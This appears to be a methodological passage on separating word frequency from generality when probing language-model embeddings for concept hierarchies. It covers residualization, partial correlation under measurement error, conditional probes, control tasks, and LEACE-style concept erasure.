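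Adjusting a hierarchy probe's score has the same weakness as matching only the test words. In both cases, the probe may already have learned to use frequency instead of generality. A researcher who wants to know what the vectors encode should residualize the label or the vectors and train a new probe.

All three formulas assume linear relationships, so the scale of the frequency variable matters. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), the most frequent and third most frequent words were 2 apart by rank but 2.3 billion apart by count. With raw counts, a handful of very common words would determine the regression. Log frequency avoids this, and adding its square, or a separate constant for each frequency band, allows for a nonlinear relationship.

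No 2025 or 2026 study that probes for concept hierarchies seems to have regressed frequency out of its labels, vectors or scores. The closest example, *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025), is about concreteness. Forty people picked the odd one out from sets of three German nouns, and the study compared the resulting similarities with distances between the nouns' vectors in five models. It then regressed one property at a time out of the vectors, fitting on up to 771 other words and testing on the 40 nouns in the experiment.

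Removing concreteness substantially reduced the match between people and models, while removing frequency or length did not. Yet distances in the two BERT models correlated with differences in word frequency, at 0.17 and 0.19. The vectors therefore contained some frequency information, but the match with human judgements did not depend on it. A hierarchy study could use the same design with depth in place of the human judgements. It would also need to regress out token count, because Iaia and colleagues averaged the vectors of split words and measured length only in letters.

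### Fitting the regression on training words only

Residualizing the whole word list before dividing it into training and test words can push accuracy below chance. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) showed this effect with brain scans in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. They predicted the gender of 217 people while controlling for brain size, which correlates with gender at about 0.63.

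Regression on the whole dataset can make the correlation between a feature and the label smaller than it would be by chance. If that correlation is exactly zero over the full list but positive among the training words, it must be negative among the test words. The probe learns the positive relation and therefore does worse than chance on the test words.

The remedy is to fit the regression on the training words and adjust the test words with the same constants and weights, repeating this for every cross-validation split. This removed the negative bias in both the brain data and the simulations of Snoek and colleagues. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain encodes familiar people and places, used this procedure to remove the effect of name length.

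Snoek and colleagues also tested matching by dropping people until brain size and gender no longer correlated. Accuracy came out too high because the people dropped tended to be hard to classify. Word lists matched by discarding words could have the same bias.

### Partial correlation and errors in word counts

If the researcher residualizes both the probe's score and the depth label, the correlation between the residuals is the partial correlation. With a single confound, it follows from three ordinary correlations. Write s for the score, d for depth and f for log frequency:

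r(s, d | f) = (r_sd − r_sf · r_df) / √((1 − r_sf²)(1 − r_df²))

Suppose a probe gives higher scores to more specific words. Its score correlates with depth at 0.50 and with log frequency at −0.60, and depth correlates with log frequency at −0.50. Then

(0.50 − 0.30) / √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.20 / 0.69 = 0.29.

The score still predicts depth among words of similar frequency, but less well. It would explain 25% of the variation in depth before the adjustment and about 8% of the remaining variation afterwards.

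Even 0.29 may be too high, because frequency counts contain errors. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In the paper's simulated data, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature brought the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt left it at 0.33. The ratings measured temperature imperfectly, so adjusting for them removed only part of its effect.

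The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from what it is supposed to measure. The heat ratings had a reliability of 0.4. If α is the reliability of the frequency counts and their errors are random, the corrected partial correlation is

(α · r_sd − r_sf · r_df) / √((α − r_sf²)(α − r_df²)).

| Reliability of the frequency counts | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.29 |
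| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0 |

In this example, frequency could explain the whole result if the counts had a reliability of 0.6. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating an analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities when the true value is unknown. The correlation between log frequencies from two independent corpora gives a rough estimate of reliability, though it will be too high if both corpora differ from the model's training text in the same way.

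A longer word list makes this problem worse. Suppose the score depends on frequency alone, the two correlations with measured frequency are still −0.60 and −0.50, and reliability is 0.8. The score would then correlate with depth at 0.375, and the uncorrected partial correlation would be 0.11 instead of 0. This false effect would be statistically significant about a third of the time with 200 words and almost always with 3,000, which WordNet can easily supply.

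Counts from outside corpora are still useful. White and Arase took word frequencies from one and found that sentences with rarer words had lower probabilities in every model without instruction tuning. But errors in such counts may not be random. If a corpus of film subtitles underrepresents technical vocabulary, its errors will vary with depth in the hierarchy, and the formula above won't correct for them.

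The researcher also has to decide what to count. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the frequency of an entity under all its names with the frequency of one particular name. For questions that used the entity's standard name, entity frequency still correlated positively with accuracy after controlling for name frequency, while the correlation between name frequency and accuracy was typically near zero or negative after controlling for entity frequency. The count for "automobile" may also understate how often cars are mentioned in a model's training data, so a hierarchy study could include counts for both the word and the concept under all its names.

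Controlling for word frequency in one analysis does not rule it out as a confound in another. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026), a study of 81 languages, added English word frequencies to a secondary analysis with a different outcome from the main analysis. Frequency had a clear effect there, but according to the paper, the adjusted models do not show that its main result is independent of word frequency.

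### Baseline and conditional probes

Researchers train a baseline probe to predict the same labels for the same words as the probe on the vectors, but give it only the confounds, which are log frequency, length and token count. They then report the two accuracies together. For WordNet pairs without compounds, the baseline should reach at least 73%, the accuracy from picking the more frequent word.

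The baseline should be able to fit nonlinear relationships even if the main probe is linear. In some chains, word frequency peaks at the middle levels. A linear baseline could not use that pattern, but the vectors might contain it in a form that a linear probe can read. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), which predicts language learners' proficiency from their essays, uses XGBoost as its baseline. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and here it receives only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

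Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the main probe's can hide information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that the vectors and the baseline may predict different parts of the label. If B stands for the baseline features and φ for the vectors, the usual comparison is

Perf(φ) − Perf(B),

where Perf is the performance of a probe on that input. Conditional probing instead calculates

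Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0]).

One probe receives the vectors and the baseline features, which are the word's frequency, length and token count. A second probe receives the same features with zeros in place of the vectors. The difference in their performance shows how much the vectors add to the baseline features.

Suppose general and specific words differ on average by one standard deviation in frequency and by 0.8 standard deviations in a noisy signal of generality that is unrelated to frequency within each group. The table gives each probe's AUC for three kinds of vector.

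| The vectors contain | Baseline alone | Vectors alone | Both | Simple difference | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frequency only | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| the generality signal only | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| both | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

In the second row, the simple difference suggests that the vectors are worse than useless, although they contain generality and no frequency at all.

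Hewitt and colleagues used the method to measure what later layers add to a model's input vectors. In ELMo, the simple difference for parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second, while the conditional difference fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, too, part-of-speech information missing from the input vectors lasted into deeper layers than simple differences had suggested.

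For hierarchies, using the input vector as the baseline tests something different from using frequency. The input vector of "animal" may already encode generality. A conditional difference of zero would then mean that later layers add nothing, but the model could still encode generality from the start.

Conditional probing works as a control because it subtracts the baseline's performance. Snoek and colleagues warn against adding confounds to a probe's input and looking only at its total accuracy, because extra predictors that correlate with the label can only raise that accuracy. Errors in the frequency counts are a problem here too. The vectors may reflect how often words occurred in the training text more accurately than the researcher's frequency list does. If so, adding the vectors would improve on the baseline even if they contained no information about generality.

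A baseline for a direction claim needs the confounds of both words, combined in a way that suits the probe. Cao and colleagues note that earlier probes concatenated the two words' vectors or subtracted one from the other, and they point to bilinear functions as an alternative. A bilinear function multiplies the coordinates of one vector by those of the other, so its score can depend on the product of the two log frequencies. A baseline that contains only the difference between the log frequencies would miss this effect.

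*Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts the vectors from the properties, the reverse of probing. A researcher could predict each word's vector from its depth, log frequency and token count, then repeat the prediction without depth and measure how much the error grows. If it doesn't grow, depth explains nothing that the confounds don't. But the test may be insensitive, because a property that occupies one direction among thousands accounts for very little of the total error.

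### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for memorisation, which researchers sometimes treat as a general test of a probe. In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so the probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, and a low value means the probe may have memorised its answers. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb from the word's identity alone.

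A control task does not test whether a probe relies on frequency. Its random labels are unrelated to frequency, so a probe that uses only frequency scores about 50% on a two-class control task. If that probe scores 73% on the real task, its selectivity is 23 points. This correctly indicates that the probe has found something in the vectors besides word identity, but in this case it has found only frequency.

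A control task is redundant if no test word appears in training. A probe can't predict the random labels of new words better than chance, so selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus chance. Control tasks are useful in hierarchy studies mainly when the same word appears in both training and test data, for example in different sentences or pairs.

Selectivity can mislead even as a measure of memorisation. The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% accuracy on a part-of-speech control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

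Control tasks can also target a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two to control for position. Its probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would restore success when copied into another run. Position was a confound because states from earlier positions restored success more often. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes for the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

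Frequency bands could replace positions. The researcher would shuffle the labels "general" and "specific" among words in the same band and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. That probe could still learn that common words are more often general. If it reached an AUC of 0.75 and the real probe reached 0.90, frequency differences between bands could not explain the 0.15 gap. The bands have to be narrow, as with the banded shuffle of word vectors.

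### Erasing frequency from the vectors

Erasure changes the vectors so that a linear probe cannot recover a chosen property. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to separate, say, common from rare words. It then removes each vector's component along the direction the classifier used, trains a new classifier on the resulting vectors, and repeats until a new classifier can no longer separate the two groups.

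INLP can remove much more than the target property. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) used it to erase part-of-speech information from BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), needed to remove only 17. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a third method, RLACE, which trains an eraser against a linear predictor trained to recover the concept. RLACE came close to LEACE in a test on gender but took about a hundred times as long.

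LEACE rests on a simple fact about linear probes. No linear probe can beat a constant guess at a word's group if the groups have the same average vector. This is equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate and every group label. LEACE makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that achieves this:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the average vector, W is a whitening matrix, W⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the property. The method also works for a continuous property such as log frequency, provided that one judges the probe by its squared error. For one such property f, the formula reduces to

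r(x) = x − [Cov(x, f) / Var(f̂)] · (f̂(x) − f̄),

where f̂(x) is the best linear prediction of log frequency from the vector and f̄ is the average log frequency. Residualizing the vectors uses almost the same formula, with the word's measured frequency f in place of f̂. LEACE can therefore adjust a word whose frequency the researcher does not know, once the formula has been fitted on other words.

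### What erasure leaves in the vectors

LEACE equalises averages but leaves other differences. If rare words lie further from the centre than common ones, as they did in BERT-type models, a nonlinear probe can still separate the two after erasure. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data were generated.

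A linear score can also retain some information about frequency after erasure, depending on the measure used. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal group averages do not guarantee an AUC of 0.5. Suppose that after erasure every common word scores 0 on some direction, while three quarters of the rare words score 1 and the rest score −3. Both groups average 0, yet a rare word outscores a common one 75% of the time. Studies that test claims about directions often use such rankings, so they should check the AUC for frequency after erasure.

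For a property with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened space, so erasing "common or rare" can leave differences between fairly rare and very rare words. Dividing the vocabulary into five frequency bands and erasing the band removes up to four directions and makes the average representations of all five bands equal. This handles curved relations between frequency and the representation better.

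Frequency may also remain readable within each level of the hierarchy. If a coordinate rises with frequency among general words and falls with it among specific ones, the overall covariance can be zero, and LEACE would leave the coordinate unchanged. Something like this may have happened when Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors of short biographies. Before erasure, a classifier recognised some professions better in one gender than in the other. Erasure cut the average gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors.

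### What erasure takes from generality

If the vectors encode generality and general words are more common, erasing frequency must also remove some generality. Suppose each vector has two coordinates, log frequency f and generality g, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5. Deleting the first coordinate would leave g intact, but a linear probe could still predict frequency from g. To prevent that, LEACE replaces g with g − 0.5f.

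The new coordinate correlates with true generality at √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87. If frequency and generality had originally correlated at 0.9 instead of 0.5, it would be only 0.44. A poor result after erasure can therefore mean that the vectors encoded only frequency, or that the word list made frequency and generality hard to tell apart. Adding words like "canine" and "quadruped" to the list lowers the correlation and makes the test more informative.

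A variant called SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the vectors and the label of interest while it erases the other property. In the example above, it would multiply g − 0.5f by 4/3. This would restore the original covariance with generality, but the correlation would stay at 0.87, since rescaling a coordinate doesn't change how it ranks words. The rescaling may help a probe with a penalty on large weights, which favours coordinates that vary a lot, but it can't recover information about generality that erasure has removed.

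Researchers can also erase a property inside a model to see whether the model's predictions depend on it. Later layers may rebuild the property from nonlinear traces after erasure at one layer, so Belrose and colleagues erased it at every layer in turn. Erasing parts of speech this way raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have made the model seem much more dependent on parts of speech.

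The same experiment with frequency would also need to compare questions about hypernyms with other questions of similar difficulty. A model has to use frequency to predict text well, so erasing it would probably harm predictions of every kind. The result would suggest that the model uses frequency to judge generality only if accuracy fell more on the hypernym questions than on the others.

### Frequency as a confounder or a mediator

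Adjusting for frequency can be a mistake if frequency is a mediator, a step through which a cause produces its effect. "Animal" applies to more things than "beagle", so people have more occasions to use it. It then appears more often in the training data, and the model encodes it as a common word. On this account, generality affects the vectors partly through frequency, and regressing frequency out removes a real effect of generality.

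A language model learns only from text, where a word's frequency is one clue to how general the word is. The model might even use frequency as its estimate of generality. Adjusting for frequency would then produce a null result even though the model had a crude but usable representation of generality. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* similarly warns that adjusting for many confounds at once may remove all of the signal of interest.

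The argument for adjusting for frequency is that a model must encode it anyway to predict the next token, so finding it in the vectors is no evidence that the model treats it as generality. Using frequency as a measure of generality also ranks "dog" above "canine", although "canine" is the more general term, and gives synonyms different scores when one is more common. If a supposed representation of generality makes all the same errors as frequency, calling it generality explains nothing that frequency doesn't already explain.

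Adjustment need not remove everything, either, since the depth axis that Nava and Wyart derived does not depend on word frequency.

The correlations alone cannot show whether frequency is a confounder or a mediator. As Snoek and colleagues put it, "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". In the earlier example, where score and depth correlated at 0.50, a regression of the score on both depth and frequency splits that correlation into 0.27 for depth itself and 0.23 that runs through frequency. Researchers will call the 0.23 spurious if they consider frequency a confounder, or an indirect effect if they consider it a mediator.

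The choice of analysis should therefore follow from the question:

| Analysis | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted probe | Can one predict generality from the vectors by any route, including frequency? |
| Residualization or partial correlation | Do the vectors separate general from specific words of the same frequency? |
| Conditional probe | How much do the vectors improve on a prediction from frequency, length and token count? |
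| Erasure followed by a new probe | Is generality still linearly readable when frequency is not? |
| Erasure inside the model | Do the model's answers about hypernyms depend on linearly readable frequency? |

An unadjusted probe is enough if the goal is only to sort words into general and specific. The stronger claim that a model encodes generality needs at least one of the adjusted analyses. The dispute over adjustment matters much less for claims about a word's parent, because adjusting for frequency removes little of the information a parent probe needs.

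A researcher could test whether a generality score responds to frequency itself by changing a word's frequency while keeping its meaning fixed. One way is to train a small model on text in which a random tenth of the occurrences of "dog" are replaced with "dog2", as in the earlier relabelling example. If "dog2" scores as more specific than "dog", the score depends on frequency.

Synonyms allow an easier version of this test on existing models. "Car" and "automobile" belong to the same WordNet synset and so have the same depth, but "car" is far more common. If a generality score were consistently higher for the more common synonym across several hundred such pairs, it would be tracking frequency or something correlated with it, such as word length or informal style.
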